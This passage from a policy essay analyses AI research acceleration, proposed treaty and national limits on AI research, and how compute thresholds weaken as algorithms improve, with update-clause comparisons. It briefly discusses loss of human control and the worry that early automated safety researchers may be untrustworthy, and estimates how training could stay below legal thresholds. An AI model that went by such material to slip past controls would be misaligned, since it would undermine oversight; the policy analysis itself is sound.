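If AI does more of the research, progress should accelerate as each better model helps to build the next one sooner. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The best later evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and tentatively attributed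 about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

That estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which may not represent real research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

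Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. So Anthropic, like the treaty drafters, thinks knowledge of how to automate research should be kept from others.

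METR's estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's September finding. It includes newer, unreleased models, and METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below a doubling.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. In informal polls they estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. In a review in May, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports revealed little about the level of risk. The two figures could both be roughly right, though, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before:

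overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes half the work twelve times faster, the whole job becomes only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8 times faster. Review, waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next would then take up most of the time.

Waiting for experiments could be the hardest of these to reduce, since even an automated researcher needs chips to test its ideas. Scher notes that published studies disagree about how far compute limits research. METR's researchers saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, but said they weren't confident about this.

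thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Yet METR's researchers heard from staff that research still advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

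If METR is right, a company has roughly doubled its pace of progress, mostly by methods that the British bill might allow because people remained in charge. The bill's test of material autonomy would then be a poor proxy for the speed of progress, although it may still be a good one for loss of human control.

Scher suggests a test that doesn't depend on approval. A treaty might require that computer code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data and that the finished model score below a set level on tests of its ability to do AI research. Officials could check the first condition from the training data, but the second has the usual weakness of capability tests. The code limit would also make it hard to train a model for the bank's repair agent or any other serious programming tool.

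### The objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary if ASI is as dangerous as they believe. They hope the restrictions would do negligible damage outside AI, though the restrictions might have to be fairly broad within it.

They also cite precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. The United States also controlled cryptography as a munition until 1996, but strong encryption software had spread around the world by then, so this precedent is also a warning. The most encouraging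 precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to attempt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, although no huge commercial industry depended on those experiments.

The vagueness of the restrictions makes the loss of freedom worse. A cautious researcher will avoid anything that might count as advancing "toward ASI", and a university's lawyers will be even more cautious. Scher and colleagues propose letting researchers ask the Research Controls division for a ruling. In a later paper, Scher adds that researchers could register their plans in advance, but concedes that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. A ruling would at least protect people who asked first and turned out to be wrong.

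#### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Algorithms are harder to detect than chips. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's draft would let anyone own 16 H100-equivalents without inspection. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which of its discoveries worked at scale.

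The main reply to the enforcement objection is that few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
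| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Up to tens of millions |

Governments could interview the people in the first two groups, track where they work and reward those who report violations. Scher also expects most researchers to stop if the work becomes a crime. He guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. The estimate of how many people have the needed skills is more useful for preventing the next improvement to today's methods than for preventing a wholly new approach, which could come from someone outside the first two groups.

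Researchers could also move to a country that hadn't joined the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes making it illegal to assist banned research anywhere in the world and paying former AI developers to do safer work, much as an international centre in Moscow did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. A government with a secret laboratory is a harder problem, because it can refuse to let inspectors into classified sites.

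Automated research would undermine the argument from small numbers. Once AI systems can do the work, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any experts, so there are fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. One advantage, according to Scher, is that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people that way. His list of 28 possible ways to verify a research ban includes software that watches employees' computers, sting operations, and lie detectors, whose reliability is scientifically unproven. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

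#### The effect on safety work

A research ban could also obstruct safety research, which the treaty is meant to allow time for, because safety and capability research often use the same methods. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it then helped turn language models into successful products. Article VIII doesn't restrict safety research as such, but it doesn't explicitly exempt it either.

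The British bill goes further by including the development of "evaluation methods" and the testing of AI systems in its definition of AI research. A laboratory whose agents had material autonomy in designing safety tests could therefore commit the same offence as one whose agents designed its next model.

Some researchers hope that AI will eventually do most of the safety research, which a ban of this kind would prevent. Scher and colleagues consider that plan an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to do such research may not be trustworthy themselves. That is a reason not to rely on automated safety research, but it doesn't justify a life sentence for someone who uses AI agents to write better safety tests. Parliament could exempt the automated design of safety tests from the ban but require a licence for it. The licence would need to restrict who sees the results, because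 a developer could use a test that reveals a model's weaknesses to decide what to train next.

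## Calculating how long a fixed threshold lasts

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because better methods weaken any limit on computation. A drafter can use a short formula to estimate how fast a limit will weaken.

Suppose that training a model able to break into well-defended networks without help takes C FLOP today, and that better algorithms and data divide this figure by g every year. After t years the same capability takes C ÷ gᵗ FLOP. It falls below a legal threshold of T FLOP after

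t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the threshold is 10²⁴ and g is 3, then t = ln(100) ÷ ln(3) = 4.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 4.2 years. After that, somebody could train the model without crossing the threshold.

The table repeats the calculation for several published values of g. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The other two columns show when the capability could be trained on hardware that nobody would inspect under that draft. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and one RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 4 × 10²¹.

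| g (yearly factor) | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

These figures assume that g stays constant, that it is the same for large and small training runs, and that anyone trying to evade the law knows the best methods. They also assume that the chips run all year without a fault and that the model fits in their memory. The last assumption is doubtful for the gaming card, whose 24 gigabytes can hold only about 1.5 billion weights during ordinary training. If a capability needed a bigger model, the card would be unable to produce it for longer than calculated here, however little arithmetic the training required.

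For ASI itself the formula has a more basic problem. Nobody has built it, so nobody knows C.

### How researchers estimate the rate

The figure of 3 a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It starts from a scaling law that relates a model's error to its number of weights, N, and the number of tokens in its training data, D:

error = E + A ÷ Nᵅ + B ÷ Dᵝ

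E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset became, and the other letters are constants. Ho's team assumed that better methods have the same effect each year as multiplying the number of weights, N, by eᵃ and the number of training tokens, D, by eᵇ. They estimated a and b from hundreds of language models built between 2012 and 2023. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given error falls by a factor of g = eᵃ⁺ᵇ each year.

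This method treats every laboratory as equally good at any given time, which Ho himself now calls clearly false. It also covers only the initial training run, not post-training.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) replaced the error with a capability score calculated from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation, they used three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. On average, a model's score rose by 0.168 for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of its training compute. The scores of leading models rose by a further 0.297 a year that extra computation didn't explain. That gives g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

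Each family has only four models, and the estimate depends heavily on which family is used. Llama 2 gives 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different, and their full range is 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes closer to what a drafter needs, because it measures how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a given capability level has shrunk since 2023. Across the levels that its author, Aaron Scher, chose, the median reduction was 16× a year, and an average using weights he also chose was about 60×. Results for single levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, so the average depends heavily on a few unusual models.

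A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the high result came from two models trained wastefully on huge amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Other objections remain. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and newer models often use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, the commenter predicted that the compute needed to match one strong DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year, and Scher thought this quite likely. Scher's overall estimate is 20× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

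In 2026 Ho reviewed all of this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess, including post-training, was a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He added that the guess might change from day to day.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the models studied. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various inventions of the past decade. At that scale they could account for a total improvement of less than 100-fold, while Ho's 2024 paper had found a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

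Most of the missing improvement seems to come from the transformer, because its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments, the advantage was about 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the scale of training runs in 2023, added the effects of other inventions, and got a total improvement of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

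This matters because the formula needs the savings that future methods will bring compared with today's, and the older estimates measure savings compared with methods from years ago. Much of the progress they recorded may have come from companies training larger models, at sizes where the transformer, invented in 2017, brings greater savings. Someone who starts with a transformer already has that benefit. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can therefore look exponential compared with an old method even when there is none compared with a current one.

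If they are right, 3 a year could be too high. But their largest experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the extrapolation from that scale heroic. Capabilities also improved over the year before Ho's review with little growth in training compute, and the transformer's growing advantage can't explain that improvement.

Better data may explain it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. By the end of the period, better data alone had cut the computation needed 12-fold and better recipes alone 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it by an average of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. They expect this to understate progress at leading companies, because their models were tiny and they left out synthetic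 data and material written by paid experts.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, reached a similar view of past progress, but noticed that new architectures and optimisers such as Muon were beginning to contribute more.

| Estimate | g | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 | 1.5–64 | Initial training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Leading models, excluding distilled ones |
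| MIRI | 16–60 | 2–200 | Catching up with a known capability, including post-training |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | One researcher's best guess for all training |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Not stated | Known inventions, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | Small models trained on public data |

The right value depends on whether a model already has the capability. Once a company has trained the network-breaking model, others know that it is possible and can train smaller models on its answers. MIRI's catch-up rate includes that advantage, so a drafter worried about an existing capability should plan for about 16 a year. The lower estimates are more plausible for a capability that no model has yet, because developers have nothing to copy.

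The apparent importance of better algorithms also depends on the capability chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that they look unimportant when the target is easy, because an old method can reach it with a little more computation. Legislators will mostly care about hard targets, where better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress because an old method might need an enormous amount of computation.

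### How the cost falls

Chips also get cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. The two improvements multiply, so a training run that costs K dollars today will cost K ÷ (1.3 × g)ᵗ dollars in t years.

The next table starts from a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs about $140 million today, and shows what the same capability would need three years later.

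| g | FLOP needed | Cost at today's chip prices | Cost if chips also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $650,000 | $300,000 |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²² | $34,000 | $16,000 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | $650 | $300 |

The last row is hard to believe because it implies that anyone could train the equivalent of a $140 million model for the price of a cheap phone, using no more computation than Boizard and colleagues needed for distillation alone. A rate of 60 may hold for some capability levels over some months, but it probably can't last three years.

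Over those three years, cheaper chips cut the cost by a factor of 2.2, much less than better methods do at any of these rates. But under a rule that counts chips, they also lower the price of a cluster that stays within the limit. If prices follow the same trend, the price of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored will fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $230,000 in 2028, and many more people will be able to afford one.

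People who combine the two trends can easily count the same saving twice. Suppose a new chip does arithmetic faster with shorter numbers, and engineers adapt their training method to use this. A company might record the saving as better software, while an economist might record it as a better chip. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this mistake when he guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Its author admits to having no experience of training language models.

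The same essay breaks down the fall in the cost of GPT-2-level training that Leahy and Alfour cite. The cost fell about 600-fold over seven years, which the author attributes to hardware (6-fold), learning algorithms (5-fold), better data (8-fold) and programs that make fuller use of the chips (2.5-fold). The four factors are guesses, but they show why dollars and FLOP give different answers. Fuller use of the chips saves time and money without reducing the number of operations, so a FLOP threshold doesn't reflect it. Algorithms and data together cut the FLOP needed 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year, close to what Patel and Han found at a similarly small scale.

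### Jumps and new paradigms

A constant rate hides how uneven progress is. The transformer brought a sudden jump, and some estimates of its size are much higher than the factor of 7.2 that Scher and colleagues cite. Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho's 2024 paper puts it at a factor of 60, and they themselves estimate about 77 for the computing scale of 2017.

If researchers made another 60-fold improvement just after a treaty came into force, the threshold in the first example would last less than six months instead of the estimated 4.2 years. Historical averages already include such jumps, so progress between them must be slower than average. In most years, a drafter who relies on the average will slightly underestimate how long a threshold will last, but in a year with a jump they will greatly overestimate it.

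A jump can come from correcting a mistake rather than from an invention. Until 2022 developers followed a faulty rule for dividing computation between the size of a model and the amount of data. DeepMind researchers corrected it that year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at the scale of 2023. The mistake had made little difference in small experiments, so people with few chips had no easy way to notice it.

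Using more computation to run a model could have the same effect as a jump. Ansari thinks heavy inference could cut the training compute needed a hundredfold, which would lower the figure for the network-breaking model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP at once, whatever the value of g.

A new paradigm would be worse for a threshold than a jump. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts that something other than language models will eventually produce human-level AI, using very little computation and no large body of training data. If so, a training threshold would never have covered the dangerous system, and updating the number would not help. The prediction rests on an argument about future AI, and nobody has demonstrated such a method. It is a good reason not to rely on a compute threshold alone, but a poor basis for choosing the number.

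### When somebody publishes the weights

The decay formula applies to people who want to train a model, but most of them would rather download one. If a company publishes a model with the dangerous capability, the threshold no longer blocks access to that capability, even if training such a model still takes far more than T.

This could happen sooner than the dates in the first table. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Some leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of their best models, so an American capability might be free to download within a year. The table gives 1.1 to 4.2 years before anyone could train it with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A country that sets its threshold by the formula alone would account only for training, the slower of the two routes.

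Published models also provide a rough check on the rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4, outperformed it, and took about a sixth of the computation if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right. This implies a g of at least 2.8. The true rate was higher because the newer model was better, but we can't tell how much higher from one comparison. Epoch AI similarly compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same amount of computation, and estimated a rate of 2 to 5 a year.

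To work out g from the lag, an analyst also needs both companies' training compute, which the leading American companies no longer publish. A company that is six months behind and relies only on better methods would need 1.7 times less compute than the leader at g = 3, or 7.7 times less at g = 60. But it might equally have caught up by buying more chips.

### When a threshold covers too many models

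Better methods let dangerous models stay below a fixed threshold, which will also catch more harmless models as training budgets grow. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models in general. At that rate, a developer whose biggest training run is 10²⁴ FLOP today would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ in about 20 months, and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ about 20 months later.

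Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4 became the first. That is about 14 new models a year. In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Reaching the low end of the 10²⁵ forecast would take about 21 new models a year from June 2025, and reaching the high end would take nearly 80.

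Such growth may not continue. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts that the growth of training compute will slow by around 2029, because investors will run short of money or chip factories short of capacity. It predicts that AI progress will slow only two or three years after that. A fixed threshold would then catch fewer new models, while better methods would continue to let developers train dangerous ones with less compute than the threshold.

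The two errors can occur together. If g is 6, then in two years training the network-breaking model will take 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European threshold. A company that trains an unremarkable office assistant with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP will still have to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, which would exempt the office assistant but leave the network-breaking model even further below the threshold.

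Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the law singles out the most advanced models for closer inspection, as Europe's does, the threshold should rise as the industry advances, or officials will spend their time on models that are no longer considered advanced. If the law is meant to prevent a particular capability, the threshold should fall as methods improve, because a model that can break into networks remains dangerous even when better models exist. A legislature with both aims needs two thresholds, one that rises and one that falls.

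### Whether the window is closing

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, argues that if progress continues unchecked, control based on computation will probably become infeasible at some point, for example when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. It cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, by the first table, it would take 2.5 to 9 years before one card could train a model with a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now, or longer if the card's memory is too small.

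Before then, governments would have to lower the threshold for monitored data centres, then look for smaller and smaller clusters elsewhere. Each reduction would subject more owners who have done nothing suspicious to monitoring, and the inspections would be more intrusive.

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and sorts them by how easily anyone could undo them. Company lobbying and a refusal to admit inspectors count as reversible. Better algorithms and new paradigms are "almost impossible" to reverse, because a published method can't be made secret again. Training a dangerous model is also almost impossible to reverse, even if its developer never releases it, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the model on many chips, and no known procedure could prove to a rival government that the developer had deleted them all.

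Barnett also argues that there will be no clear sign when it is too late, so governments should act early. They could track chips, keep chipmaking in a few countries, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power in large data centres, all without stopping any AI development now. This is persuasive as long as the measures stay cheap. But the lack of a warning sign would justify acting early at any date, and governments can't use it to decide how much to spend. People who think g is 2 and people who think it is 60 could both accept his argument but disagree completely about how urgent it is.

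#### Slowing the methods down

But g isn't fixed. If research limits halved the pace of progress, a g of 6 would fall to about 2.4, and the time until 10²⁴ FLOP was enough would double from 2.6 years to 5.1. Lowering the threshold tenfold while g stayed at 6 would add only 1.3 years. If Scher is right that a ban would cut research effort to a tenth or less, and if progress fell in proportion, the same threshold would last more than 25 years. Research restrictions therefore affect how long a treaty lasts far more than its FLOP threshold does.

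Gundlach and colleagues think that restricting computation may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because the benefits of some of the most valuable improvements appear only in large training runs. If so, the first table is too pessimistic for a world that had adopted MIRI's treaty, since all its rates come from years when companies were free to build ever larger models.

If most progress comes from better data, a ban on new algorithms would leave much of it untouched, and inspectors would have to police routine work such as filtering web pages. Some of that work has a natural limit, though. Patel and Han note that most of the datasets they used are selections from the same collection of web pages, and people can improve a fixed collection only so far.

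AI systems that do research are the other danger to a fixed threshold. Ho expects a shortage of computation to hold them back, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. At that pace, the computation needed for the network-breaking model would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five months.

#### Relying on a stronger frontier

People who oppose a halt can reply that the capability would be less dangerous by the time it needed little computation. Suppose again that g is 6 and that the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year. By the time someone can train the network-breaking model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the leading companies' largest runs will use about 38 times as much computation as now, with methods 100 times as efficient. Banks and governments could use the resulting stronger models to find and repair the faults that the weaker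 model would exploit.

This works best where defenders can act quickly. A software company can release a fix within days, although many customers will install it late. Biology is harder, because a model might help somebody design a pathogen in a week while a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Scher and colleagues don't think any defence would work against ASI, and they regard the stronger frontier as the main source of danger.

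The two replies also conflict. Research limits slow the spread of dangerous capabilities by holding back the frontier, but defenders who rely on better models need the frontier to keep advancing. A government could try to give the best models only to defenders, but it would still have to let someone train them, and stopping others from copying them would then depend on how well that developer guarded the weights.

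## Keeping the definition up to date

A fixed limit weakens every year as methods improve, so drafters also need an update clause that sets out who may change a definition or threshold, how, and how fast. The table compares the update clauses in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, ControlAI's bill, the European and Californian laws, and a U.S. Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Senate bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy detailed information about any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before they deploy it.

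| Rule | Who starts a change | Who can stop it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, ordinary change | Director-General of the Technical Body | The United States or China | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues, urgent change | Director-General | The United States or China, after 30 days | None |
| UK bill, new precursor resource | Home Secretary | Either House of Parliament, within 40 days | About three weeks, by convention |
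| UK bill, new precursor skill | Home Secretary | Either House, by voting against it | Usually several weeks |
| EU AI Act, compute threshold | European Commission | European Parliament or Council | Three to six months after the Commission acts |
| California's SB 53 | Department of Technology, in a yearly report | Legislature or governor | About a year |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Secretary | Either house of Congress, or the president | As long as a new law takes |

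### A treaty with two vetoes

In Scher and colleagues' draft, the evidence for a change would come partly from tests. The Technical Body may test any model trained within the limits to see how much capability a given amount of training now produces. It would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform much better. But developers of the larger permitted models may use only approved techniques, so tests on those models would miss a method that somebody had kept secret.

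If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it by consensus. An ordinary change seems to stand unless a member vetoes it, so if the Council did nothing, ordinary changes would remain in force and urgent ones would lapse. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue an urgent change as soon as it lapsed. A government that objected might want to dismiss the Director-General, but the other government could presumably prevent that by withholding its consent.

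A threshold that nobody changes gets looser as methods improve. If every change needs consensus, a government that wants weaker controls can get them by vetoing each reduction, without persuading anyone to relax the limits. The government most tempted to do this would probably be the one with the better algorithms. Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, which it would be if unchanged limits stayed equally strict.

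An urgent change might also have no legal force inside the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, had made after the United States ratified it. The court treated those decisions as political commitments, which Congress could turn into law. Unless Congress had given the Director-General's changes legal force in advance, an American company might be free to ignore a new threshold that its government had promised to respect.

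Treaty members outside the Council would have little influence. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could adopt anything, and according to MIRI's summary it might never include anyone except the United States and China. A member that disliked a change could leave on 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up its larger chip clusters. Scher and colleagues sensibly kept the Council small so that it could act quickly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which have far more voters, have never been amended.

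### Ministers and parliaments

ControlAI's bill leaves most updates to the definition to the Home Secretary. Unless the bill says otherwise, regulations follow the negative procedure, in which the Home Secretary signs them and they remain law unless either House votes to annul them within 40 days. The House of Commons last annulled regulations this way in 1979. Adding a resource, such as electricity, to the list of precursors would follow the negative procedure. Adding a new skill needs the affirmative procedure, in which both Houses must vote in favour but can't amend the text.

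Adding new accelerants was evidently meant to need the same vote, since working on one can lead to life imprisonment. But in the May draft, the subsection that should require the vote refers to itself instead of to the power to add accelerants. Read literally, the draft would let the Home Secretary create a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment with no vote in either House.

The bill's six-monthly review covers the assessment that justifies the precautions developers must take. The Home Secretary has no duty to review the lists of resources, skills and accelerants. The closest substitute is an annual report to Parliament on international risks, which must identify any new accelerants. An emergency direction is much faster, but it applies to a single developer or operator and lasts at most six months. The Home Secretary can renew it any number of times, after a review and a statement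 of reasons to Parliament.

*Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. To do this, the Commission consults national experts and adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council of member governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

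As of late November 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have used this power. The AI Act's official text, which includes changes up to 27 July, still gives 10²⁵ FLOP, and there is no sign of a later amendment. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

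The same internal note gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria officials use to designate models below the threshold. If the Commission raises the threshold first, it will exempt some large models before it improves its means of catching small ones. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model that deserves designation, but the panel is new. It held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

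California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. The Department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, so the requirement had not led to any change by late November 2026. A bill passed in the 2027 session would normally take effect at the start of 2028, more than two years after the governor signed the original law. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, it will by then be about a twelfth of what it was when the law was signed.

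Hawley and Blumenthal's clause is even slower: the Energy Secretary may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. Congress could already change the definition by passing a law, so the clause mainly gives one official the job of proposing changes. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill a great first step, partly because the Department of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. That recommendation could include "adaptive governance", which might include a faster way to update the definition.

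However, regulators can be slow to respond even when the procedure is fast. American export officials can rewrite their chip rules without a vote in Congress, but they still took a year to restrict NVIDIA's A800.

### What a review interval costs

Suppose that each review sets the threshold at exactly the right level. By the next review, the computation needed for the same capability will have fallen by a factor of

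drift = gᴿ

where g is the yearly factor by which better methods reduce it, and R is the interval between reviews in years. The table uses three of the published values of g.

| Interval | g = 3 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 4 | 7.7 |
| One year | 3 | 16 | 60 |
| Three years | 27 | 4,100 | 216,000 |

The time it takes to adopt a change also increases the drift. If officials review the threshold annually and then need six months to change it, the drift reaches 5.2 when g is 3 and 64 when g is 16.

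A regulator can allow for drift by setting the threshold lower than it needs to be on the day of the review. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today and g is 16. With annual reviews, the threshold would have to start at about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to still be low enough a year later. With six-monthly reviews it could start at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers could use about four times as much compute for harmless training before reaching it. Frequent reviews therefore benefit developers as well as safety officials, although the extra work has to be funded.

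None of the rules above lowers its threshold automatically to account for expected drift. A legislature could, for example, have the threshold divided by three every year unless someone acted to stop it. The next table shows how far the threshold would be from the right level just before the third annual reduction, compared with perfect reviews and with no change at all.

| Procedure | g = 3 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
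|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27 | 4,100 | 216,000 |
| Automatic division by three each year | 3 | 455 | 24,000 |
| Perfect annual review | 3 | 16 | 60 |
| Perfect six-monthly review | 1.7 | 4 | 7.7 |

An automatic reduction does as well as a perfect annual review if the legislature has guessed the rate of progress, g, correctly. If progress is faster, the threshold falls far behind, though an automatic reduction still does nine times better than never changing the threshold. If progress is slower, the threshold becomes too strict. At the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, three reductions would leave it at about a third of the necessary level.

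Real reviews would be worse than the perfect ones in the table. Published estimates of g run from 1.57 to 60, so reviewers would be guessing too, and they might fail to agree. If they did, an automatic reduction would still go ahead. In a treaty where two governments each hold a veto, it would then be up to the one that wanted a looser limit to persuade the other to stop the reduction. The Montreal Protocol similarly set dates by which countries had to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and it lets a two-thirds majority bring those cuts forward for everyone.

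Developers would also know the limit years in advance. A single large cut each January might tempt them to rush training runs through in December. Lowering the limit by about 9% a month has the same effect over a year and gives them less reason to hurry.

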